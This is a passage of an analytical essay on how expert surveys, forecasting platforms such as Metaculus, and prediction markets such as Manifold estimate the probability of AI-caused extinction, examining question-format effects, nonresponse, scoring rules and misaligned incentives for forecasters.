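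The five-outcome question shows a larger effect. Its mean was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the basic extinction question. If anything, its mean should have been higher, because respondents had to assume that human-level AI arrives and could count any extremely bad outcome. A likely reason for the lower mean is that respondents had to divide their probability between the worst outcome and four others.

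The median probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The mean fell from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023, even though researchers moved their date for a 50% chance of human-level AI from 2060 to 2047. A 2019 survey of 524 researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median of 2% for the same kind of outcome.

### Newer surveys, and what they count as catastrophe

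In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% of them saw more benefits than risks in AI, 33% thought the two roughly equal and 9% saw more risks. Karanam, a member of the team, answers the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not".

The UCL figures conflict less with AI Impacts' 5% than that answer implies. In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but sees a one-in-twenty chance that it kills everyone can truthfully say that the benefits outnumber the risks. A pollster can't identify such people by asking only how the benefits compare with the risks, and there seem to be many of them.

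Researchers may have become more worried since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a November 2026 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. But we can't infer people's probability estimates from their policy views. One person might want a slowdown because they put the probability of extinction at 30%, another because they put it at 1% and think that is far too high, and a third because they are worried about jobs.

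*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, 20 of whom placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They were ranking dangers, and a respondent could rank a danger first while thinking it improbable. The interviewers also recruited people who worked at leading AI companies or had published on AI systems that improve themselves, so the result can't be generalized to the whole field.

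MIT's 2026 Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked for probabilities but defined catastrophe much more loosely than LEAP did. It counts $100 billion in damage, or a harm such as the collapse of democratic norms or privacy, so an outcome can qualify without any deaths. The experts gave five of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, even assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Two of the five were environmental harm and inequality with unemployment. A forecaster could expect both of these serious problems and still put the chance of extinction at zero.

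Two features of the method may have raised the figures further. MIT reports the experts' mean, which a minority of very high answers can pull well above the median, as happened in AI Impacts' survey. The experts also had to divide 100% among five levels of severity for each risk, with "catastrophic" as the highest. An expert who had no idea and divided it evenly would have given catastrophe 20%.

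### Percentages and "1 in X"

By far the largest effect of format comes from a survey of the public that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside the XPT. The survey asked college graduates how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100 from any cause. When the institute asked for a percentage, the median answer was 5%. In another format, respondents first saw the odds of some unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median answer in that format was about 1 in 15 million.

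The first answer, a 5% chance of extinction, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the first amounts to about 410 million expected deaths and the second to about 550. Respondents probably did not have anything like a definite probability in mind if changing how the question was asked could move their answers that far.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that a 0.1% chance feels low and a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high, although they are the same. People mostly see percentages in settings like elections, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, and odds in settings like lotteries. Someone who wants to say "possible, but extremely unlikely" might therefore write 1% when asked for a percentage and 1 in 10 million when asked for odds, and feel that they had given the same answer.

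A respondent who has no estimate ready must come up with one on the spot, relying mostly on the question itself. If nobody will check the answer, the respondent has little to gain from trying a second format and noticing that the two answers disagree. Unrewarded answers may therefore be especially sensitive to the question's format.

The experiment doesn't test that argument, because the institute changed the format but not the reward. Answers might have shifted just as much with money at stake, since an ordinary reward would have given people little reason to answer differently. Suppose a respondent believes 5%, reports 1 in 15 million, and stands to lose $1,000 times the Brier penalty. The misreport costs $2.50 in expectation, and the organiser can't settle the payment until 2100. The log score would penalise it more heavily, with an expected loss of 0.63 units, over four times the loss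 from reporting a 10% belief as 1%. Neither rule helps if the respondent has no settled belief to report.

The experiment also changed the answer format and the list of examples at the same time. Another commenter suspected that the list caused most of the effect, and proposed showing some people examples of rare events as percentages and others examples of common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die. Rewarding accuracy for some members of each group would show whether rewards make people harder to sway. Researchers would have to ask about unlikely events that resolve within months, since they could not pay out on extinction.

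An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the question format affected the tournament's participants less than the public. The employee argued that most of the experts had already formed views on these risks, which left less room for the question to shape their answers, and that superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The commenter who had raised the problem agreed that the effect was smaller for participants but was not reassured. If the format changes the public's estimates by a factor of nearly a million, it could affect experts much less and still change their estimates by a factor of a thousand.

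AI Impacts gives different reasons to doubt that the 5% answer in its own survey is an artefact of the percentage scale. Someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents gave 10% or more, and these can't all be failed attempts to express a tiny number. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave similar or somewhat higher answers than those who had not, though one would expect lower answers from them if reflection exposed the artefact.

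I find the first two points less persuasive because the percentage scale, besides affecting rounding, may suggest what size of number is reasonable.

A person with a vague sense of danger may settle on 5% because it looks modest beside 50%. The comparison between groups is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to spend time thinking about it.

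Question format certainly affects researchers' answers to some degree. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of human-level AI, and asked others for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years and the second group's a wait of 34. That twofold difference is far smaller than the factor of 750,000, but none of AI Impacts' extinction questions asked for odds, so researchers can't be compared directly with the public.

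### Who answers

Only 15% of the people invited responded, so the opinions of the other 85% matter a great deal. On the five-outcome question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If fewer than about 49% of nonrespondents would have done the same, the median for everyone invited would be below 5%. A gap of that size, about ten percentage points, between respondents and nonrespondents would not be surprising.

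Some researchers decline to take part because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich was invited but declined after reading the questions. The article objects that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. In 2024, AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons. Only 12 responded, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research.

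AI Impacts has reasonable evidence that nonresponse has not distorted its survey results much. About 15% of the people who look at the questions leave without answering any, and many of them probably leave before the third page, where extinction first comes up. Of those who answer at least one question, 95% reach the end. Response rates differ between groups, but the known differences would bias the estimates in opposite directions. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who studied as undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the overall rate and gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

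The best evidence that campaigners aren't responsible for the figure comes from people with no stake in the debate. Among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median was also 5%. But these respondents are the most likely to have made up a number on the spot, so the fact that they gave the same one as everyone else makes the problem of format harder to dismiss.

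Surveys that people seek out are much more exposed to self-selection, as the Harvard audience's 50% median illustrates. Epoch AI describes the participants in a survey about AI progress in 2025 as roughly "junior AI professionals". Three-quarters of them put the chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes above 10%, about twice the share of AI Impacts' respondents who gave at least 10%.

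### What insiders say in public

In September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Other researchers at Anthropic and its competitors followed with probability estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at over 10%, although Common Dreams reports that he considers present models low-risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave an estimate of at least 10% and called it "ridiculously high", according to the Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave a conditional estimate of 70% within three years, according to Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

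Company leaders have mostly been vaguer. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Elon Musk at 10% to 30% and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at more than zero. Geoffrey Hinton has talked of wild guesses, but he told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", as Harford reports.

Statements like these lack the fixed wording of a survey, and details get lost quickly. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" but a few lines later gives his deadline as 2030, which cuts the period by more than half. Other statements give no number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk", which could mean 2% or 40%, of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

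Critics think the numbers serve other purposes. Shendruk argues that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes and from who profits from them. Prediction Market Prof (2026), in *There's a 100% Chance AI is Going to Kill Us All*, suggests that companies may be using fear to sell their products, but prefers another explanation, offered as a guess, that they can't afford to keep spending so much on data centres and safety gives them a respectable excuse to stop. This explanation predicts that the companies will soon cut their investment.

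Coxon describes pressure in the opposite direction. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he denies that the warnings are a marketing stunt and says that many executives and senior researchers soften their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. Such pressure is plausible, because an employee who frightens investors or invites regulation may face consequences. But the evidence for it is one former employee's account of conversations that nobody else can check.

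People's actions are slightly more informative. Coxon quit his job at Anthropic and accused the company of acting irresponsibly, which is poor advertising for it. His post also reached a very large audience, with 24 million views by the time Zeteo copied it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing AI development. People promoting a product don't usually ask governments for ways to slow its development. But a company that wanted an excuse to spend less would also welcome a slowdown that bound its competitors, so the statement is consistent with both sincerity and Prediction Market Prof's theory.

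People who gain nothing from a frightening answer provide a better test. Hinton left Google in 2023, and his estimate of 10% to 20% overlaps with the 10% to 25% given by Amodei, who still runs an AI company. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among both academic and industry researchers. Of the researchers who answered its basic extinction question, 47% gave 10% or more, and they had no audience to impress. So an estimate of 10% doesn't need a commercial explanation. Hubinger's claim is bolder than the survey respondents', however, because he expects that much risk within ten years and their question had no deadline.

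### The case for asking without a reward

The advantage of a survey is that it can reach many people. AI Impacts got answers from thousands of researchers because it asked for only 15 minutes of their time, and few of them would have joined a tournament lasting months. With so many answers, careless errors in both directions largely cancel out in the median, but errors caused by the question itself remain because they push everyone the same way.

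Researchers also know the technology, but that has not made them reliable at forecasting it. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. Klainerman notes that by October 2026, OpenAI was publishing a collection of manuscripts on its AI's progress in mathematics. Grace and colleagues themselves write that AI researchers' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

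AI Impacts defends the surveys on more modest grounds, arguing that governments choosing between rushing AI and regulating it already rely on somebody's guess about the future, and that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. The surveys also refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, even if every individual estimate is badly wrong.

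Not rewarding accuracy is an advantage when asking about extinction, because it gives respondents no incentive to report a probability closer to zero. A researcher who believes the probability is 5% and one who believes it is 50% both receive $50 from AI Impacts, whatever they report.

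## Forecasting platforms that reward accuracy with reputation

Forecasting platforms score their users whenever a question resolves and publish the scores, whereas AI Impacts' survey respondents will never receive a score for their answers. Some platforms also offer cash prizes, but for most users the reward is a reputation for accuracy.

The main example is Metaculus, a site where anyone can put a probability on a question and revise it until the question closes. It has collected forecasts of human extinction since 2017. Its scores reward honest forecasts on ordinary questions, although some of its rankings and prizes encourage other behavior. On questions about the end of the world, these rewards seem to have little influence on what people report.

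### How a forecast earns points

Metaculus uses the log score because one of its main aims is to forecast unlikely events with large consequences. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes two versions. The baseline score compares a forecast with a coin toss, and the peer score compares it with other users' forecasts on the same question. If q is the probability a user gave to whatever actually happened, then:

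Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ q)

Peer score = 100 × (ln q − the average of ln q among the other users)

Suppose one Metaculus user gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance and everyone else gives it 1%. If no catastrophe happens, that user gets a baseline score of +85, compared with +99 for the others, and a peer score of about −10. If one does happen, the user's baseline score is −232, compared with −564 for the others, and the user's peer score is +230. Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%, so someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has to either overstate it at least a thousandfold or not forecast.

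A forecast stands until the user changes it, and Metaculus averages the score over the question's scheduled duration. For example, on a five-day question that resolves "yes", a user might make no forecast on the first day, say 40% on the second and 70% on the third, make no change on the fourth, and say 80% on the fifth. The daily scores would be 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for an average of +27. If a question resolves early, the remaining days count as zero.

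That last rule can annoy users who were right, but scores that leave it out can reward wild exaggeration. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found this flaw in the scoring of Good Judgment Open, the site from which the company Good Judgment recruits superforecasters. They imagine an event that has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks and otherwise can't happen, on a question that stays open for a year. If the event happens, the question ends and the first two weeks make up the user's whole score. If it doesn't, those weeks make up only 2/52 of the score. A user who reports q for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected penalty of:

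0.1 × (1 − q)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × q²

A user who believes the probability is 10% does best by reporting 74%. A question about an AI catastrophe has the same structure, so under this kind of scoring, users would do best to report a much higher probability than they believe.

Metaculus publishes a community forecast for each question, which is the median of its users' forecasts, weighted toward recent ones. Until November 2024 it also calculated a "Metaculus Prediction", which gave more weight to users with better track records.

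### Leaderboards, medals and prizes

One Metaculus leaderboard adds up each user's baseline scores, which favours people who answer many questions. Another averages each user's peer scores. When Metaculus first tried the averaged ranking, the winners had answered fewer than five questions each and been extremely lucky. Metaculus then tried a minimum of 30 questions, and the winners were people who had answered barely more than 30. It now treats anyone who has answered less than the equivalent of 30 full questions as if they had answered 30, and scores the missing questions as zero.

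Metaculus awards gold medals to the top 1% of users in each ranking, according to its *Medals FAQ*. Separate rankings cover periods of one, two, five, ten or more years, and each question belongs to the shortest period that contains it. A question that closes in 2100 therefore can't help anyone win a medal this decade. Even if a catastrophe settled it in 2040, the question would stay in its original ranking.

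Metaculus has a good reason for this rule. Suppose ten questions each have an even chance of resolving "yes" this week and will otherwise resolve "no" in five years. A user who says 99% on all ten will look very accurate next week, when about five have resolved "yes", but overconfident in five years, when the rest have resolved "no". On questions about catastrophes, people who say 0% have the early advantage.

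Metaculus awards cash prizes only in tournaments. Since March 2024, a user's share of the prize money has been proportional to the square of their total peer score. Squaring gives users an incentive to gamble, because a certain total of 100 has a square of 10,000, while an even chance of 0 or 200 has an expected square of 20,000. Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" if a tournament has enough independent questions, since luck then matters less.

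### The forecasts for AI catastrophe

Metaculus' best-known forecasts of AI catastrophe come from its "Ragnarök" series, which splits the problem into steps. Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018) covers a fall from any cause within five years or less. The next question is whether AI will be responsible for such a catastrophe if it occurs. *Probability of AI caused disaster* quotes its terms, which require a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". A third question is whether an AI catastrophe, if there is one, will reduce the population by at least 95%. According to *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*, a 2022 post by the creator of the series, that reduction has to happen within 25 years.

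| Question | Community forecast | Forecasters | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by 10% within five years, by 2100 | 33% | 413 | October 2025 |
| If so, AI is the cause | 25% | 468 | mid-2026 |
| If AI is the cause, population falls by 95% | 30% | 329 | mid-2026 |
| Humans go extinct before 2100, from any cause | 1% | about 1,800 | October 2025 |
| AI reduces the population below 5,000 before 2100 | 1% | 44 | around the start of 2025 |
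| Humans are extinct five years after human-level AI | 1% | 70 | October 2024 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about an 8% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. LEAP's experts gave 5% for a very similar event over the same period. Multiplying by the third row as well gives 2.5% for near-extinction. These products are rough, because different people answered each question and a product of medians may not match anyone's estimate.

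*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* complained that Metaculus' forecasts seemed to contradict each other. At the time, the community gave extinction from any cause 0.3%, while the Ragnarök questions implied about a 12% chance of a 95% fall in population from any of the risks in the series, which include nuclear war and engineered pathogens as well as AI. A 95% fall isn't extinction, since it would leave some 400 million people alive. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) asks about extinction itself, and its page links to another question, where the forecast for extinction within 20 years of such a collapse is 22%. With that figure, the old Ragnarök forecasts implied an extinction risk of almost 3%, about nine times what the community gave when asked directly. The forecasts in the table cover AI alone, so they can't be compared with that 3%. They imply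 about a 0.5% risk of extinction through AI, which is compatible with the 1% for extinction from any cause.

The third Ragnarök forecast has varied widely. In October 2024, Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* showed a 68% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people, based on 226 forecasters. A few months later, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) showed 45%, after only 15 more people had answered. By August 2025 it was 22%. Some users may have had good reasons to change their minds, but a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts can change a lot when a few people happen to visit the page and enter forecasts.

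The 1% medians also conceal a deep split. The mean answer to Metaculus' *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* was 19.1%. If half the forecasters gave 1% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 37%. On Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, where the mean was 13.2%, the more worried half must have averaged at least 25%. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.)

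### Picking questions and copying the crowd

A proper score rewards honesty on the questions a user answers, but on most platforms users choose which questions to answer. Sempere and Lawsen show that a user who has an average Brier penalty of 0.09 and wants to keep it low should skip every question with a true probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly.

Scoring forecasters relative to the crowd can also discourage them from correcting estimates of rare events. Sempere and Lawsen calculate that if the crowd gives an event 5% and a user knows it won't happen, answering 0% improves on the crowd's score by only 0.00125 points. Good forecasters average improvements of 0.05 or more, so the answer would lower their average. A forecaster who discovers that the crowd's estimate of a catastrophe is too high may therefore score better by not submitting a forecast.

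Users who want medals soon also have reason to avoid questions that close in 2100. Yet about 1,800 people have answered jzima's question on extinction, most of them presumably because the subject interests them.

Forecasters can also score well without knowing much by copying the community forecast. Because the Brier penalty is convex, the average forecast always scores at least as well as forecasters do on average. One of the two authors, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster at the time, thought that a new user who copied the community median on every question could reach the top 100 within a few months. Copied forecasts add no information and make the median slower to respond to news.

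Metaculus now hides the community forecast at first, usually for two or three days. This has little effect on a question that stays open for 80 years. The reveal date on jzima's question is the day after it opened, so nearly all its forecasters could see the community forecast before giving their own.

Competition also discourages people from explaining their forecasts, since a good explanation helps their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen quote a top-ten Metaculus forecaster who had been writing fewer comments after "realizing that it's better for me not to share". Seven of the top ten commented on 15% or fewer of the questions they answered. This is a serious loss for forecasts of AI catastrophe, because readers may learn more from a forecaster's reasons than from the number.

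Metaculus has since fixed some of these problems. In 2023 it replaced its old points with the baseline and peer scores, and credited Sempere with the idea behind the peer score. It also gives medals for comments that other users upvote. In 2024 it changed the peer ranking so that joining a question late no longer lowers a user's average. But the peer score still measures users against one another, so a forecaster who shares a discovery gives up some of the advantage it brings.

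### Why a prize for first place rewards exaggeration

When only the best score wins, a forecaster cares about beating the others but not about the margin. This can reward misreporting, which *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates with two forecasters who believe 80% and 90%. The same problem arises with rare events. Suppose you believe an event has a 10% chance and your only rival will report 5%. If you report 10%, you win only if the event happens. Reporting 4% instead means you win whenever it doesn't happen, which raises your chance of winning from 10% to 90% by your own estimate, while increasing your expected Brier penalty by only 0.0036.

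With more rivals, the incentive can be to exaggerate upward instead. If you believe 1% and the others' reports run from 0.1% to 5%, you can't win by reporting 1%, because the person who said 0.1% will beat you if there is no catastrophe and the person who said 5% will beat you if there is one. Your only chance may be to report 6%, which wins only if a catastrophe happens.

The winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games said he had modelled the other entries as well as the games, then chosen the forecasts most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 other players on five numerical questions, under Metaculus' scoring rule. Honest answers put this forecaster in the top three 13.5% of the time, and distorting two answers raised that to 17.3%. With about ten questions, distorting any one answer helped much less.

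Witkowski and colleagues prove that no competition can always give a strict reason for honesty if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner. There are infinitely many probabilities to report but only finitely many possible winners, so some different reports must lead to the same result. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn better odds. They call it ELF, for Event Lotteries Forecasting. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier penalty, each forecaster's chance of winning is:

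1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The others' scores are outside the forecaster's control, so the best way to raise this chance is to maximise one's own expected score, which means reporting honestly. Like Edi Karni's fixed-prize method, this also works for forecasters who dislike risk. In the two-person example, you would estimate your chances as follows:

| Your report | Highest score wins | ELF lottery |
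|---|---|---|
| 10% (honest) | 10% | 50.1% |
| 4% | 90% | 49.9% |

Under ELF, honest forecasting improves a forecaster's chance of winning, but only by about 0.2 percentage points. Winning is a poor basis for a reputation because it is mostly luck. Even the best forecaster has at most a 2/n chance of winning a single lottery, or 2% in a field of 100.

A second version, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize. This requires the questions to be independent, but questions about AI often aren't, since a sudden jump in AI capabilities could change the answers to dozens of them at once.

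Both versions also need a score with upper and lower limits, which rules out the log score. The lottery can't take place until the questions resolve, so neither version helps with questions about extinction.

### When the points arrive after everyone is dead

Metaculus' scoring FAQ makes no exception for extinction. If humans die out, no administrator will be left to resolve jzima's extinction question, and if they survive, it will resolve "no" in January 2100. One user pointed out, half-jokingly, that forecasters can therefore earn the most points by reporting the lowest probability allowed. A commenter on *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* thought at least some forecasters take this advice seriously.

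Another commenter replied that hardly anyone could expect to benefit, because the user would have to be alive in 2100, Metaculus would have to exist, and the user would have to still care. A third put these chances at 1%, 6% and 15%, or about 1 in 10,000 combined. Someone who believes the probability is 10% would gain 15 baseline points in 2100 by reporting 0.1% instead. A 1 in 10,000 chance of benefiting makes that gain worth less than 0.002 points today, so even a slight wish to be honest should outweigh it.

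The forecasts suggest that most users aren't trying to maximize their points. If at least half were, the median forecast for extinction would be 0.1%, but it is 1%. The third Ragnarök question provides a stronger test. An average person has about a 5% chance of surviving a catastrophe that kills 95% of people, compared with up to 90% for a milder one. Someone who cared only about points they would survive to receive, and who believed the probability was 30%, would report about 2%. They would report 30% only if they believed the probability was 89%.

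A minority of forecasters could still distort the median. If three in ten reported the minimum to earn points, the median would fall to about the 29th percentile of the honest answers.

The danger of skewed forecasts is greater when the wait for a question to resolve is only a few years. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading user of another platform, CSET-Foretell, on a question about antitrust lawsuits that could resolve "yes" soon but would probably take five years to resolve "no". By then, the user wrote, "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions". On such questions, this impatience encourages forecasts that are too high.

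If the points don't matter, users have no reason to lie, but they also get no reward for working on the question for an afternoon. The platform is then an unrewarded survey of people with practice at forecasting. Practice may help them handle small probabilities, but they still disagree. Samotsvety (2024), a group of experienced forecasters, published its members' estimates of the risk of an AI disaster. One member reasoned about a million deaths within ten years, a far lower threshold than LEAP's. The six estimates ran from 1% to 40%, with a combined figure of 9.7%. One forecaster reported wavering between 0.2% and 20%, almost as wide a range as Metaculus' users show on extinction.

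Reputation once made a large difference to the figures Metaculus published. The Metaculus Prediction gave more weight to users with good records and adjusted for their past errors. It implied less than a 4% chance of a 95% fall in population from all the risks in the Ragnarök series, when the community's forecasts implied 12%. Those records came from questions that had already resolved, so none of them concerned extinction. Since Metaculus retired that forecast, a user with ten years of excellent scores has had no more influence on the published number than a newcomer who answers on the same day.

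## Prediction markets in play money and real money

Traders who have been right have more money to stake, so they have more influence on a prediction market's price. This works well when winners can collect soon and spend what they win. In a market on AI extinction by 2100, "no" buyers have to wait more than 70 years to collect and "yes" buyers can never collect, yet the price looks the same as one in an election market.

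### How a price becomes a probability

If a contract pays $1 when an event happens, someone who gives the event a 30% chance expects to gain on average by buying it for less than 30 cents or selling it for more. Selling is equivalent to buying a "no" contract. The price settles where buying and selling balance.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe a contract on the departure of John Poindexter, a Pentagon official criticized in 2003 over a plan for a market in geopolitical risks. The contract, offered by a betting exchange, paid $100 if he left by the end of August. On August 12 he published a letter saying he would resign on the 29th, and the contract closed that day at 96. In a truly efficient market, they explain, nobody can forecast better than the price does by combining polls or other information. A market can be efficient even if some traders are foolish,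 as long as those whose trades set the price are not.

Even without foolish traders, the same beliefs can produce very different prices. *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (Page and Clemen, 2013) reviews the theory. Suppose 100 traders have $100 each, and 90 of them think an event has a 1% chance while the other ten think it has a 20% chance. If they care only about expected profit, they will all stake all their money. At a price of 10 cents, the ten traders spend $1,000 on 10,000 "yes" contracts, and the 90 spend $9,000 on 10,000 "no" contracts at 90 cents each. The market balances at 10%, although 90% of the traders think the chance is 1%. In this model, the price equals the share of the money staked on "yes".

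Traders who dislike risk hold some of their money back. If they all have logarithmic utility, the price equals their average belief, which here is 2.9%. So a reader can't tell from a price of 10% whether the typical trader believes 10% or 1%.

Traders may also make mistakes or have other motives. Page and Clemen cite evidence that people overweight small probabilities and spread their estimates too evenly over whatever answers a market lists. Someone who wants to sway public opinion might accept a loss to move the price. Experimenters who tried this mostly failed, but one team reported success on the Iowa Electronic Market, an exchange for election contracts.

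Thin trading makes small probabilities especially imprecise. In November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered "yes" on a valuation below $1.25 trillion for 2.4 cents and "no" for 99.4 cents. Anyone who put the chance between 0.6% and 2.4% would have expected to lose money by buying either contract. Polymarket displayed the midpoint, 1.5%. A gap of under two cents would hardly matter for a probability near 50%, but here it covers a fourfold range.

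### Manifold's markets on AI extinction

Manifold gives new users 1,000 units of its play currency, mana (Ṁ), and lets them write questions and decide how to resolve them. AI Impacts explains that users could buy or earn mana and donate it to charity but couldn't withdraw it.

One of the busiest AI questions on Manifold is whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2100. The page *Markets by James Dillard* showed a price of 14% in June 2026, with 814 traders and 4.2 million mana traded. Metaculus' median on a similar question was 1%, but this gap doesn't show that Manifold's users are more worried. Prices behave more like means than medians, and the Metaculus mean was 19.1%, so two crowds with the same beliefs could produce both the 14% price and the 1% median.

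Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* resolves "no" if at least one human is alive on January 1, 2030. Its creator told traders that the question was meant to resolve "yes" if nobody was alive, but couldn't promise to resolve it. The creator also pointed out that the question counts only biological humans, so "yes" holders could still spend their mana if everyone had uploaded their minds to computers by then.

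A commenter on that market noticed that its price was below that of a question on AI wiping out humanity. The two prices are inconsistent if both questions use the same deadline and definition of extinction. For example, if a "yes" share costs 5 cents for extinction from any cause and 8 cents for extinction by AI, a trader can buy "yes" on the first and "no" on the second for 97 cents and receive $1 if humanity survives. The commenter blamed the inconsistency on poor reasoning about probabilities and on incentives that are harmful when the question is extinction. But even a trader who saw the mistake might not tie up mana for years to gain 3%.

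Some questions give traders no financial reason to prefer any answer. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* lists several, including "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" and one about whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly. The leading answer to the first was a slow takeover of resources, with an engineered pandemic second, but every answer pays only if everyone is dead. A commenter called such markets "mana-weighted polls", which seems right, because the price shows which answers people with mana wanted to support.

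Manifold's record on other questions isn't much help in judging its estimates of AI catastrophe. According to the help text on Manifold's *ML researchers’ median probability of existential risk from AI*, the site's forecasts are within 4 percentage points of the true probability on average. That accuracy is respectable for elections, but a 4-point error could mean estimating a 1% risk at 5%.

### Questions that leave the winners alive

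Asking about a smaller disaster is one way to let "yes" buyers collect. Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* requires the deaths to fall within three months. It stood at 5% in March 2025, with seven traders. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. On that view, "yes" buyers can collect only in the rarer cases where AI kills about half a billion people and Manifold keeps running. Lowering the threshold helps only if traders think AI might kill that many people without killing everyone. For someone who expects a disaster to kill either very few people or everyone, the survival weight stays close to zero at any high threshold.

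Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* covers disasters that nearly everyone would survive. In February 2026 its prices implied a 36% chance by 2050 and 78% by 2100, but only eight people had traded, and their trades totaled Ṁ338, about a third of what Manifold gives a single new user. The list of answers may have raised the figures. Seven of the eight options are dates and the other is "never", so a trader who had no idea and spread their estimate evenly across them would put the chance by 2100 at 87.5%. The rules also exclude incidents in which the operators knew of the risks and ignored them. Read strictly, this could rule out a disaster at any company that had warned of one.

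Another approach is to bet on what people will think later. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, traders bet on the result of a poll that the market's creator plans to hold in 2100. Philosophers, superforecasters, AI professionals and any superintelligences will say what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or a fate worse than extinction, before 2075. The price was 38% in September 2025.

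If the poll takes place, humanity will have survived, so traders on both sides can hope to collect. One commenter objected that the experts will have enormous hindsight bias because they will know that the disaster didn't happen. Another replied that people have estimated the risk of the Cuban missile crisis without that problem. If the first commenter is right, traders should price the contract below the risk they themselves see, which would make 38% strikingly high. But that price is weak evidence, because 17 people had traded only Ṁ388 on the contract. The gap between 38% and the 14% on Dillard's market doesn't measure the effect of the survival problem either, because the two questions have different deadlines and only one counts fates worse than extinction.

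A market can resolve sooner if it predicts the results of a survey already under way. Manifold's *The probability of extremely bad outcomes* (2024) resolves on the answers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey of researchers. Traders have a sound incentive to be accurate, but they are predicting the answers of researchers who aren't rewarded for accuracy. If the survey's wording pushes researchers towards 5%, a good trader will bet on 5%.

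Manifold's market *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* resolves "N/A", meaning no answer wins, if humanity is gone, so traders need to consider only futures in which they can collect. But the four prices always add up to 100%, so they don't measure how likely those futures are. The prices are also easily moved. Between July and September 2025, the price for "AI winter", a long stall in progress, fell from 42% to 33% while the number of traders rose from 27 to 28. "Benign superintelligence" stood at 27% in September, but the market's creator had ruled that this answer wins even if a malign superintelligence has killed many people, as long as the species survives.

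### What traders can bet real money on

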